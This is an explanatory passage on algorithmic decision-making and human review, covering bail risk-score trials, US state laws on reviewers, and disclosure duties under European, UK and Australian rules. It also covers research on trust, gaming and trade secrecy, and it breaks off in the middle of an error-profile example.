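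Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how court staff calculated the score in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The researchers could therefore see how often judges agreed with a recommendation they had never been shown. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report that across 1,891 cases, judges' decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when they saw it and 69.9% of the time when they didn't.

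Seeing the software's output changed, on balance, fewer than 6 in 100 of the judges' decisions, but an investigator with only the three-quarters figure might conclude that they were following the software that often.

Judges who saw the software's recommendation also overrode it more often when it recommended cash bail. They released the person on a signature in 48% of those cases (162 of 335), and required cash in 11% of the cases where it recommended release on a signature (70 of 613).

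The score had little overall effect on the decisions, but Imai and colleagues found some signs that it affected men and women differently. Judges who saw it seemed to become more lenient towards women at every level of risk, and stricter with men whom it rated as risky. The score appeared to widen an existing gap between men and women, and had little effect on racial differences. These were preliminary results from the first year of the trial. If they are right, the way judges used a tool that ignores sex widened that gap, and an audit of the tool alone could not have detected this.

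Utah's judges used the same tool quite differently. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, with 9,855 cases, in which judges worked from paper files without a hearing. These judges were much harsher than the tool. They set cash bail where it recommended release in 46.1% of all cases in which they saw its assessment, and in 52.7% of all cases in which they didn't. Including the few cases where they were more lenient than the tool, they departed from its recommendation in about 52% and 58% of cases respectively. Seeing the assessment raised agreement by about six percentage points, almost the same increase as in Wisconsin.

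The Wisconsin judges went against the tool in about a quarter of cases, mostly to be more lenient, while the Utah judges went against it in about half, mostly to be stricter. The label "decided by a judge who saw a risk score" would be true of both groups' decisions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Wisconsin data to simulate extra judges with various biases and examines how those biases shift the measured effect. Likewise, an employer that tests its software with one team of recruiters should be careful about assuming that another team would get the same results.

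Utah's records are also unusually good for tracing a decision. The researchers obtained everything the judges had in front of them, including the police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Few employers could provide a complete record of what their recruiters saw.

### A recommendation can matter more than the score

Kentucky's courts had been giving judges risk scores for decades when, in June 2011, a new law began recommending no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), a plain account of the economist Alex Albright's research, explains that defendants got points for things like a pending case (7 points) or a previous conviction for escape (3). Judges saw only whether the total made the person low, moderate or high risk. In the months before the law, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released people without money bail in only 32%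 of those cases.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants just below the high-risk line with those just above it, before and after the change. The two groups were nearly alike, but only those below the line got the new recommendation. The law also made judges consider the risk levels, which some had ignored, so Albright estimated the effect of that requirement and removed it. The recommendation alone raised the rate of lenient bail by 30–40% for defendants near the line, even though the prediction had not changed.

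Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can shift blame to the recommendation. Similarly, a recruiter who interviews someone the software marked "reject" may have to explain why she ignored it if the person turns out badly. A decision record should therefore include exactly what the screen showed, since "54" and "54: not recommended" could lead to different decisions about the same applicant.

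Judges still often ignored the recommendations. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. Release is a broader measure than lenient bail, because many people who get money bail pay it and go free.

In slides on the same research, Albright reports that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. As in the worked example, people with the same score got the same recommendation, but here real judges overrode it at different rates. The finding isn't in the abstract of the 2025 paper, so it may need more checking. People with equal scores may also differ in ways that a judge can see.

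Albright also cites work by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac as evidence that decision-makers may respond to a score differently depending on the age or social class of the person being scored. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, so a judge who goes easier on a 19-year-old than the score suggests may be applying a principle that the score leaves out. An investigator can tell this apart from prejudice only if the judge records a reason.

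### Whether requiring a reviewer helps

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against relying on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He looked at 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The policies depend on reviewers noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes.
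2. Research shows that people mostly can't do this reliably.
3. An agency can nevertheless point to the reviewer to justify using an algorithm that would otherwise be too flawed to adopt.
4. When the algorithm harms someone, the reviewer can end up taking the blame instead of the people who bought or built it.

Green argues that agencies should justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public scrutiny.

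The University of Washington study supports his second step, at least for people who had four minutes and only the same CVs to go on. The bail trials support it less. In Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the tool's recommendations did not make judges more accurate. They also found that the tool alone would have done worse than the judges, imposing cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble.

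Defenders of human review can therefore argue that it works under certain conditions. The Wisconsin judges held a hearing, where lawyers sometimes told them about the person's job and family, and were free to depart from the recommendation. A recruiter who sees only a score and a short profile has neither the extra information nor the time. Software can also give a reviewer useful information. In the two hiring experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with the help of reports from AI interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from CVs. This gain in accuracy does not by itself show whether different groups of applicants fared equally.

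In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, the design of the task affected how people checked an AI's output. The 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that they were told an AI had taken from company reports. Every question had a right answer, which is rare in hiring. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and they flagged fewer figures than the others. Their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66%), because they also wrongly flagged fewer correct figures. A bonus for the top performers made no real difference.

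Many HR systems similarly make disagreeing more work than agreeing, because they ask a recruiter for a reason only when she overrides the score. An employer could ask for a short reason whether she accepts the score or overrides it, which would also improve the record.

Participants who were sceptical about AI missed fewer errors than those who liked it. Overall, participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit, but only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Bias in a score is probably more like the second kind of error, because a score of 54 doesn't look wrong, and a recruiter would have to know how the software treats foreign job titles to suspect it.

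These results are compatible with Green's argument, because he doesn't object to review that has been shown to work. They suggest that an employer should have to show how often its reviewers override the system in each direction for each group, and what share of deliberately wrong scores they caught. An employer that can show neither has little basis for calling its reviewers a safeguard.

### What Colorado and California ask of the reviewer

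Two American state laws that take effect in 2027 set out what a reviewer has to do. Colorado's SB 26-189, on automated decisions, defines "meaningful human review". California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, covers firing and disciplining workers. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it the No Robo Bosses Act in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*. The table uses the text of the Colorado act and the signed California text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

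| | Colorado SB 26-189 | California SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Decisions | Jobs, housing, lending, insurance, education and others | Discipline and dismissal of employees |
| When someone must review | Afterwards, if the person got an adverse outcome and asks, "to the extent commercially reasonable" | Before the employer acts, if it relies primarily on the software |
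| What the reviewer must do | Consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and not default to the software's output | Corroborate the decision, using the software's data or other relevant information |
| What the reviewer must have | Training, authority to change the decision, and information about the software's purpose, limits and main factors | No stated qualifications |
| If the reviewer disagrees | She can change the decision | The employer may not use the output |

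The applicant the insurer rejected could request a review in Colorado but would have no rights under SB 947, which doesn't cover hiring. Colorado's definition sets a much higher standard for the reviewer, but that standard applies only to the review, not to the recruiter who made the original decision in 14 seconds.

In California, a person must review the decision earlier, without anyone requesting it, because an employer may not rely solely on software to fire someone. This check can be weak because the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose an insurer's software flags call-centre staff whose calls run long, and employees with foreign accents have longer calls because customers ask them to repeat themselves. The reviewer checks the call logs, finds that the times are accurate and confirms the dismissal. The employer has complied, but the software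 will keep flagging the same group. The reviewer also has no reason to look at the staff the software did not flag, some of whom may have worse records.

Under Colorado's definition she would have to consider the primary evidence, which would probably mean listening to some calls. That might be enough for her to notice the problem. An earlier draft of SB 947 was closer to Colorado's definition, since it would have required the reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis.

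SB 947 gives employers a reason to keep good records. In a case about the review requirement, once someone shows that an employer used software to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the law. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. The penalty is only $500 per violation, but they can also seek punitive damages and lawyers' fees in court. A union contract can waive the law if it protects workers from algorithmic management in other ways.

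Neither law requires an employer to compare its reviewers' decisions across groups. Colorado bars reviewers from defaulting to the software's output, but a recruiter who defaults to it only for older applicants would be hard to catch by looking at one case at a time.

### What a truthful label would say

Under SB 947, a worker fired primarily on the basis of software output will get a notice stating this and stating that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. Since the employer can't use an output that nobody has corroborated, every notice will include the same statements. They will be true, but they won't help an investigator tell a careful review from a quick one.

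A label for a decision influenced by AI needs to include what the software recommended, what the reviewer looked at, whether she saw the recommendation before deciding, and whether she followed it. For the insurer's applicant, it might read, "Our software scored your application 54 out of 100. We send applications below 60 for a quick review. A recruiter rejected your application after seeing your score and a short profile, without opening your CV." If a recruiter had reviewed the application properly, it might read, "A recruiter read your CV and decided to reject your application before seeing our software's score."

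Few employers will want to send the first version, but everything in it comes from the decision record. The letter still can't show whether the recruiter treats some groups' scores differently, so the employer would also have to tell regulators or auditors how often scores are overridden in each direction for each group.

Employers often don't record what the recruiter thought of an application before seeing the software's score. Without that record, the employer can't truthfully say either that the software decided or that it made no difference. It can say that a recruiter rejected the application after seeing the score, and that it doesn't know what she would have done without the score.

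## What people are told, and how they react

Few laws would require an employer to tell a rejected job applicant that no person opened her CV. Most allow the employer to tell her less, or to tell her before she applies, when she can't know which details will matter. What she is told may also affect whether she applies, how she presents herself, how much she trusts the employer and whether she complains.

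### A privacy policy, a notice or an explanation

An organisation can describe its software in a general notice, usually a privacy policy, which covers everyone it deals with. It can also tell people about the software just before using it on them, for example on an application form, or explain a decision after making it. The insurer's privacy policy might mention that it uses software to assess applicants, and a notice on the form might add that a recruiter will see the score. Only an explanation after the decision can include her score of 54, the threshold of 60 and the two years of experience that the software found in her CV.

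The table compares what six sets of rules require when a decision meets their thresholds.

| Rules | Before the decision | After the decision | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Articles 13 to 15 | Privacy notice: that automated decisions happen, "meaningful information" about their logic, and the likely consequences | On request: a copy of the person's data and an explanation of how the company used it | May 2018 |
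| EU: AI Act | Notice that a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about the person | On request: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Notice: 2 December 2027. Explanation: unclear |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D and draft guidance | Privacy notice, as under the GDPR | Information about this decision and what in the person's case influenced it | Law: February 2026. Guidance: still a draft in spring 2026 |
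| California | Notice when or before the business collects the data: which kinds of data affect the output, how the business uses it, and what the human does | On request: the output, the parameters behind it and how the business used it | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado | Notice that the organisation uses the technology; a prominent public posting is enough | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, without a request: the decision, the technology's role, and how to get details, correct data and seek a review | 1 January 2027 |
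| Australia | Privacy policy: kinds of data used, kinds of decisions programs make alone, and kinds they contribute to | Nothing | 10 December 2026 |

The most detailed European ruling on explanations came from a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator turned a customer down because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data, and its information suggested that she was creditworthy, despite the refusal. A court in Vienna asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

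In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the EU's Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. Sending a complex formula or describing every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

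For the insurer's applicant, such an explanation might be, "With six years of relevant experience, you would have scored 67." She would see the mistake, because her CV lists six years. But the company can choose which change to mention. If living 20 km closer to the office would also have raised her score above 60, the insurer could mention her experience and leave out the distance, which is more likely to stand in for ethnicity or income.

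Other people's scores were the only item on the Vienna expert's list that could have shown how the company treated anyone else, and the customer has no automatic right to them. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the case, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

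### When the AI Act's duties start

The AI Act's notice and explanation duties also cover decisions that a person makes with a high-risk system's help, but EU lawmakers have postponed some of these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An employer's duty under Article 26 to tell applicants that it uses such a system starts then.

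It is less clear when people can start asking for explanations under Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, describes the delay as covering Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies hiring software as high-risk is in the postponed part. An employer could therefore argue that it doesn't have to explain anything until December 2027. A rejected applicant who wants an answer sooner would do better to rely on the GDPR, if software alone decided her case.

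Since August 2026 the Act has also required that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot, unless this is obvious. An applicant interviewed by an AI voice will therefore know that an AI asked the questions, but not whether a person or an AI made the decision.

### What the other rules would tell the applicant

In California, a job applicant gets most of her information before the decision. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the notice she receives must also describe what would happen if she opted out of automated assessment. After the decision, she can ask for the specific output, such as a score of 54. Businesses must either let people opt out or let them appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. One exception covers software that only assesses an applicant's ability to do the job, provided that it works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.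 The applicant can't check whether the software meets these conditions.

In Colorado, the employer can post one notice for everybody, but has to write to each applicant it turns down. The statute also lets her correct wrong data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". She could get the insurer to change two years of experience to six, but would need to request a review to have her score of 54 reconsidered. The statute doesn't list the score among the details she can request.

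Under draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, organisations would have to give people information about their own case. Repeating the privacy notice would not be enough. The ICO requires "decision-specific information about the actual outcome", as quoted in a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026, so the final wording may differ.

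Australia's federal rule only requires organisations to disclose automated decision-making in their privacy policies. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, acknowledges in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) that the rule gives people no right to request information or contest a decision, and doesn't oblige organisations to notify them individually. Since 1 July 2026, Western Australia has required the bodies it regulates to do more, including notifying people and letting them request human intervention.

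The federal regulator published guidance on 30 September. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, the guidance counts fixed rules, spreadsheets with automated formulas and generative AI as computer programs, and under it, policies should contain information that people can reasonably understand. Organisations generally don't have to disclose source code or exactly how an algorithm works. The insurer could probably comply with a few sentences explaining that it uses applicants' qualifications and employment history to produce a shortlist.

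### What one person can find out

A good explanation of a decision can reveal a wrong fact behind it. In a 2012 study, the US Federal Trade Commission helped about 1,000 people check their credit reports. About one in five disputed something and got a credit bureau to correct it, and for about one in twenty participants the correction was large enough that they might have got a cheaper loan. People could spot these mistakes because they knew their own debts and addresses better than the bureau did.

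An applicant might also discover that the decision used information she didn't expect. If the insurer tells her that it used the distance from her home to the office, she doesn't need to understand the model to object that the job is remote.

A rejected applicant can't tell from her own explanation whether her group does worse. Suppose software passes 30% of group A and 15% of group B, and the two groups are equally well qualified. It rejects 85 of every 100 applicants from B. At A's rate it would have rejected 70, so 15 of the 85 lost out because of the gap. All 85 may get truthful explanations about their experience or test scores, but none can tell whether she is one of the 15. None of the rules in the table requires the organisation to tell her B's pass rate.

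### Pooling requests and complaints

People can find such a gap by pooling what they learn. If random members of both groups shared their results, about 120 from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 15%. But volunteers aren't random. People who got the job seldom ask how it happened, so a pool is likely to be nearly all rejections, like the plaintiffs' evidence against Workday.

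When volunteers pool their explanations, these are more useful if they include the scores and the inputs, because analysts can then compare volunteers with similar qualifications but different scores. Volunteers can also give their age, sex or ethnicity, which the organisation may never have collected.

In 2018 two German campaign groups, AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, ran OpenSCHUFA, a project that asked people to request their credit reports from the agency SCHUFA and donate copies. Thousands did, and journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed the reports. They found that SCHUFA had rated some people as risky despite holding no negative information about them. The volunteers weren't a representative sample, so the journalists could raise questions about the scoring but couldn't measure how it treated any group in the population.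 Uber drivers have also pooled access requests to find out how the company's software managed them.

Complaints can also lead a regulator to examine the data. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences. New York's Department of Financial Services then examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. The couples had noticed a real difference in limits, but only the regulator could compare them with other applicants of similar credit standing.

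### How many people read notices or ask for a review

The OAIC's research found that 89% of Australians think they should have a right to know when an automated decision uses their personal information and could affect them. Far fewer people read the documents that would tell them. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 university students to sign up for an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. Almost all the students missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child.

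An applicant may read a rejection letter more carefully than a student reads terms of service, because the letter is short and affects her, but she still has to act on it. KFF, a health research organisation, found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the claims denied in 2023 by insurers selling plans on HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance marketplace. Insurers upheld 56% of the denials that patients appealed, so 44% of appeals succeeded. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the success rate would be lower if everyone appealed, but some of those who didn't appeal would have won.

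If 1% of the 390 people rejected by the insurer's ranking asked for a review, the company would hear from about four. It would learn much more by treating each successful review as a sign of a wider fault. For example, if it found that the software had missed an applicant's years at a foreign call centre, it could rescore everyone with a job title the software didn't recognise. Colorado's review right doesn't require this, because it applies only to the person who asks.

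### Whether people mind being judged by software

People's reactions depend a good deal on the task. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee gave participants descriptions of management decisions and varied whether a manager or an algorithm had made them. For tasks that seemed mechanical, such as scheduling shifts, participants considered both equally fair. For hiring and evaluating employees, they saw the algorithm as less fair and less trustworthy, partly because they doubted it could exercise judgement.

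Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*, found a similar reaction in four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in a real organisation. Participants thought that algorithms reduced them to numbers and left out context, so they considered the process less fair than when a human made the same decision. This gives organisations a reason to explain what the software took into account, but a truthful explanation won't reassure anyone if the software did leave out context.

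People sometimes prefer software to a person. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) ran a 15-day field experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, in which either a machine or a person handed workers their lists of items to collect. The same rule produced all the lists. Workers who got theirs from the machine thought the process much fairer, by about one standard deviation, and worked 16–18% faster. Most of the job applicants to whom Jabarian and Henkel offered a choice also preferred AI.

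Attitudes towards AI have probably changed since the earlier of these studies, because far more people now use it every day. Differences in how people react to AI from task to task may last longer than their general suspicion of it.

What people are told about the software also matters. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on hiring and bail, with 1,193 people. Everyone read about an algorithm that recommended whom to interview or release. Some, chosen at random, also read that it treated groups equally, favoured historically disadvantaged groups, or favoured privileged ones.

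Participants of all political views approved of equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged, but they disagreed about favouring disadvantaged groups. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated it as positively as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as negatively as favouring the privileged. An employer that corrects its software for past bias and tells applicants so can therefore expect some of them to object. It would avoid those objections by telling them only that it uses AI.

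### Notices change the applications

An applicant who knows that AI will assess her may present herself differently. In *AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior* (2025), Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse report 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who thought AI was assessing them emphasised their analytical qualities and played down their intuition and emotions, because they believed AI valued analysis more.

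A notice can also change who applies. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2023) reports field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. Women were less likely than men to complete their applications, but the gap was smaller when applicants knew that AI would assess them. The researchers' survey suggests that women expected more bias from human assessors than from AI.

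Telling applicants that AI is involved may change who applies, which makes it harder to compare decisions by people and software. If an employer adds a notice about AI in January and its selection rate for women falls in February, the software may be biased against women, or the notice may have encouraged women with weaker CVs to finish applications they would previously have abandoned. An investigator can avoid the problem by comparing only applicants who saw the same notice, and by having people score a random sample of those applications without seeing the software's scores. A label that applicants see only after the decision can't change that round of applications, but it may affect whether they apply again.

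### What honesty costs

Admitting to using AI can make people trust an organisation less, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested this in 13 experiments. Participants judged people such as professors, job applicants and designers, and organisations such as investment funds, which either did or didn't disclose that they had used AI. Those that disclosed it were trusted less in every experiment. Trust was 16% lower among students whose professor admitted to using AI for grading, 18% lower for a firm that admitted to using it in advertising, and 20% lower for a graphic designer who admitted to using it.

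Softer wording, such as adding that a human had checked the work, didn't prevent the loss of trust. Disclosure also reduced trust among participants who liked technology, but by less. Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use. In most of the experiments, AI helped people with their own work, so the grading experiment is the closest to an employer judging applicants.

The risk of being caught deters employers from hiding AI use only if it is high enough. Suppose trust in an employer falls by 16 points if it discloses AI use and by 24 if it is caught hiding it. Hiding it then loses less trust on average unless the chance of being caught is above two-thirds (16 ÷ 24). The chance is much lower for a rejection letter, because the time of the email is usually the applicant's only clue. If being caught also brought a fine that hurt the employer as much as losing another 100 points, hiding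 AI use would be worse on average once the chance of being caught exceeded about 13% (16 ÷ 124).

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game, described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, in which some players chose whether to disclose or withhold a number. They tended to withhold bad numbers, and the other players weren't suspicious enough of those who did. The game tested the reasoning by which some economists would expect honest disclosure even without a fine. If the employers with the fairest software advertise it, applicants should suspect those that stay silent, so the next-fairest will want to speak up too, until only the worst are silent. Applicants who have never thought about hiring software are unlikely to be more suspicious than people playing a game about disclosure.

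The OAIC found some evidence of under-reporting in October 2025, when it reviewed the information that 23 Australian government agencies must publish about their operations. All 23 had legal authority to automate decisions, but only four (17%) disclosed that they used automation in decisions. Another two (9%) probably used it but hadn't disclosed it there, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the remaining 74% used it. Some of those may not automate anything. The review also doesn't show why agencies didn't disclose their use, and some may have just neglected their websites.

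Some organisations may instead disclose too much. Rountree, Bloch and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated decision-making transparency*, a briefing by the law firm Allens, that companies unsure what Australia's rule covers may fill their policies with dense detail to be safe, making them harder to understand. An employer can thus protect itself legally and avoid losing trust by mentioning AI deep in a long policy that hardly anyone reads.

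### Whether a rule for everyone removes the penalty

Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Their study tested part of the common argument that disclosure stops being a disadvantage if every organisation has to do it in the same words.

This doesn't fully refute the reply, because the experiments compared people who disclosed AI use with people who didn't. If the law makes all insurers disclose their hiring software, none of them loses applicants who dislike it to a rival that uses it without saying so. A mandate can therefore remove the competitive penalty for disclosure even if people remain as wary of AI as before.

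The penalty returns if some employers can avoid the label, as those in California may be able to with a token human review. An honest employer whose software rejects people on its own would then look worse than one whose recruiters approve the same rejections without reading them. Standard labels for human decisions would help, because rejected applicants would know that an employer who sent a letter without a label was breaking the rules.

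People learn to ignore standard wording that they see on every letter. A better rule would specify the questions an employer has to answer and leave the answers to the employer. Nobody has yet compared trust, applications and complaints before and after a whole market had to comply with a disclosure rule. Researchers could do so with Colorado and California after January 2027, using neighbouring states for comparison, but companies may send the same letters in every state, which would weaken the comparison.

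### Blaming the machine

People may trust an organisation less for using AI, but they also tend to forgive it more when the AI discriminates. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) describes eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, because they didn't think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less inclined to hold the company legally liable.

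Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found in *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?* that people were less likely to see a racial or gender gap as biased if an algorithm had produced it, and less willing to act against it. Participants, including members of the disadvantaged groups, assumed that software applies the same rules to everyone. Truthfully labelling a decision as an algorithm's could therefore reduce complaints about biased software, even from the people it harms.

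*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants who delegated a decision that harmed somebody else escaped punishment more easily if they had chosen a machine rather than a person. An employer thus has reason to leave its software out of ordinary rejection letters, where admitting to it reduces trust, and to mention it to deflect blame once somebody has found a gap in outcomes between groups.

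Courts have been less forgiving than the participants in these experiments, as the ruling in Mobley's case suggests. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for wrong advice its chatbot had given a customer about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

But most rejected applicants never go to court, so the wording of the label matters more to them. "Our system was unable to progress your application" leaves out everyone who made a choice. The insurer could instead write, "Our head of recruitment decided that applicants who score below 60 get only a quick review." This is just as true, and the applicant would know whose decision to question. Colorado's statute doesn't expressly require an employer to say who chose the threshold.

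## What may be kept secret, and from whom

If the insurer tells every rejected applicant that its threshold is 60 and which details of a CV earn points, next month's applicants will know too. Organisations withhold such details mainly on the grounds that people may exploit a rule once they know it and competitors may copy it. Both can be good reasons, but they justify withholding much less of what an investigator needs than organisations tend to claim.

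### When people can game a known rule

Suppose a benefits agency manually checks every expense claim above $5,000. If the rule becomes known, dishonest claimants will ask for $4,990, and the checks will fall mostly on honest people with large expenses. The agency then has to check far more claims or pay the false ones. According to research that Cofone and Strandburg cite, Uber drivers used online communities to work out ways around the company's software, and Uber kept updating it to close the loopholes.

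Cofone and Strandburg use "gaming" only for behaviour that gets people a benefit they don't deserve. They argue that disclosing a detail makes serious gaming more likely only if all of these are true:

1. The rule is a loose enough stand-in for what the organisation cares about that people can satisfy it without deserving the result.
2. The detail concerns something people can change.
3. Changing it costs them little enough to be worthwhile.
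4. The change improves their result without making them more deserving or giving a truer picture of them.

The $5,000 rule meets all four conditions. The insurer's typing test fails the fourth, because an applicant who practises for it becomes a better typist. The applicant whose foreign job title the software missed could raise her score by rewriting the title as "customer-service adviser", but that would correct a score that was too low.

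Accurate rules are usually hard to game. A charity that wants staff devoted to community service could look for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, or for a single ten-hour stint. It can safely publish the first rule, since hardly anyone would do that much unpaid work just to get the job. The second is easy to exploit, but it is also poor evidence of devotion.

This argument is probably weaker for written applications now that AI tools can tailor a CV to an advert in seconds. A program that once picked good candidates from their CVs may do so less well when every CV looks relevant. Secrecy would not help much, though, because applicants tailor their CVs to the advert, which is public.

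### When a rival can copy the system

The argument for trade secrecy is that it protects investment. A company may spend years finding out which data predict whether people repay loans. If it has to publish the formula, a rival can copy it for nothing and charge less. Other companies will see this and invest less in better predictions, so lenders will go on refusing people who would have repaid.

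A company might reveal its scoring formula just by telling people their scores. The October draft of Colorado's rules would have made companies give people their final score or rank on request, and Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, warned that this could let someone reverse-engineer the model. He is right about simple models. If a score is a constant plus the sum of ten inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight, then eleven people with sufficiently varied data can work out every weight from their exact inputs and scores. A learned model with thousands of interacting inputs would take far more people, and applicants rarely know exactly what a program extracted from their CVs.

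But volunteers can look for bias by pooling scores and inputs in the same way. The Chamber wanted companies to disclose only the categories of data behind a score. That would protect the formula, but it would also stop the insurer's applicant from learning that she got 54.

Cofone and Strandburg accept that trade secrecy can encourage innovation, but they think it often protects decision software for too long. A trade secret normally loses its value once rivals work it out, sometimes by taking the product apart. Rivals can't easily do this with hiring software, because each result goes to a different applicant and the employer holds the data. The case for secrecy is weaker still when a government builds its own system or pays a contractor to build one to order, because the public has paid for it. Companies can also protect some parts of a system with patents, which require them to publish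 what they protect.

The table applies both arguments to the details an investigator might want. The answers are typical ones, and there will be exceptions.

| Detail | Could people game it? | Could a rival gain much from it? |
|---|---|---|
| That the organisation used software | No | No |
| Kinds of data used | Rarely | Rarely |
| Pass rates and error rates by group | Rarely | No |
| What the model predicts | No, because the designer chose it | Rarely |
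| Names of data suppliers | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Individual inputs (features) | Some of them | Sometimes |
| Threshold | If they know how to change their score | Rarely |
| Weights and code | Often | Yes |

An investigator can use the first few rows to establish that a group does worse and that software was involved. She will often need the last few rows to find the cause, so someone outside the organisation has to be able to see them.

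### Why the organisation should not be the only judge

Cofone and Strandburg describe secrecy as a principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal but has its own interests and knows more about what it is doing than the principal does. They treat the public as the principal, and organisations that make important decisions about people as its agents.

An organisation can let the public down by building a poor system, and again by hiding it. An employer with many more good applicants than jobs pays for every bad hire but loses almost nothing when its software rejects a good applicant. If its data identify good male applicants more reliably than good female ones, it can cut interview costs by rejecting more women. This harms the women, and the employer can then say that it must keep the software secret to stop applicants from gaming it.

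Katyal (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2019, that proprietary algorithms are hard to examine through legal discovery, which makes discrimination harder to challenge. People may not even know that they have a case. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge claiming that a Facebook tool let employers show job adverts only to men. Katyal recounts that plaintiffs were hard to identify, because users can't know which adverts they haven't seen.

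### Error profiles

Cofone and Strandburg propose using a system's error profile to judge whether its owner's reasons for secrecy are credible. An error profile shows how often the system makes each kind of mistake and how the mistakes fall on different groups. In a yes-or-no decision, the two kinds of mistake are approving people who should have been refused and refusing people who should have been approved.

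A single error rate can hide a great deal. In one of their examples, a system is wrong about 10% of people overall, but about 3% of group A and 35% of group B. (These figures fit together if B makes up about 22% of the people judged.)

Even separate error rates for each group may not be enough. Suppose a lender's software decides on 1,000 applications from each group, and 500 applicants in each group would repay.

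| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 450 | 350 |
| Would repay, refused | 50 | 150 |
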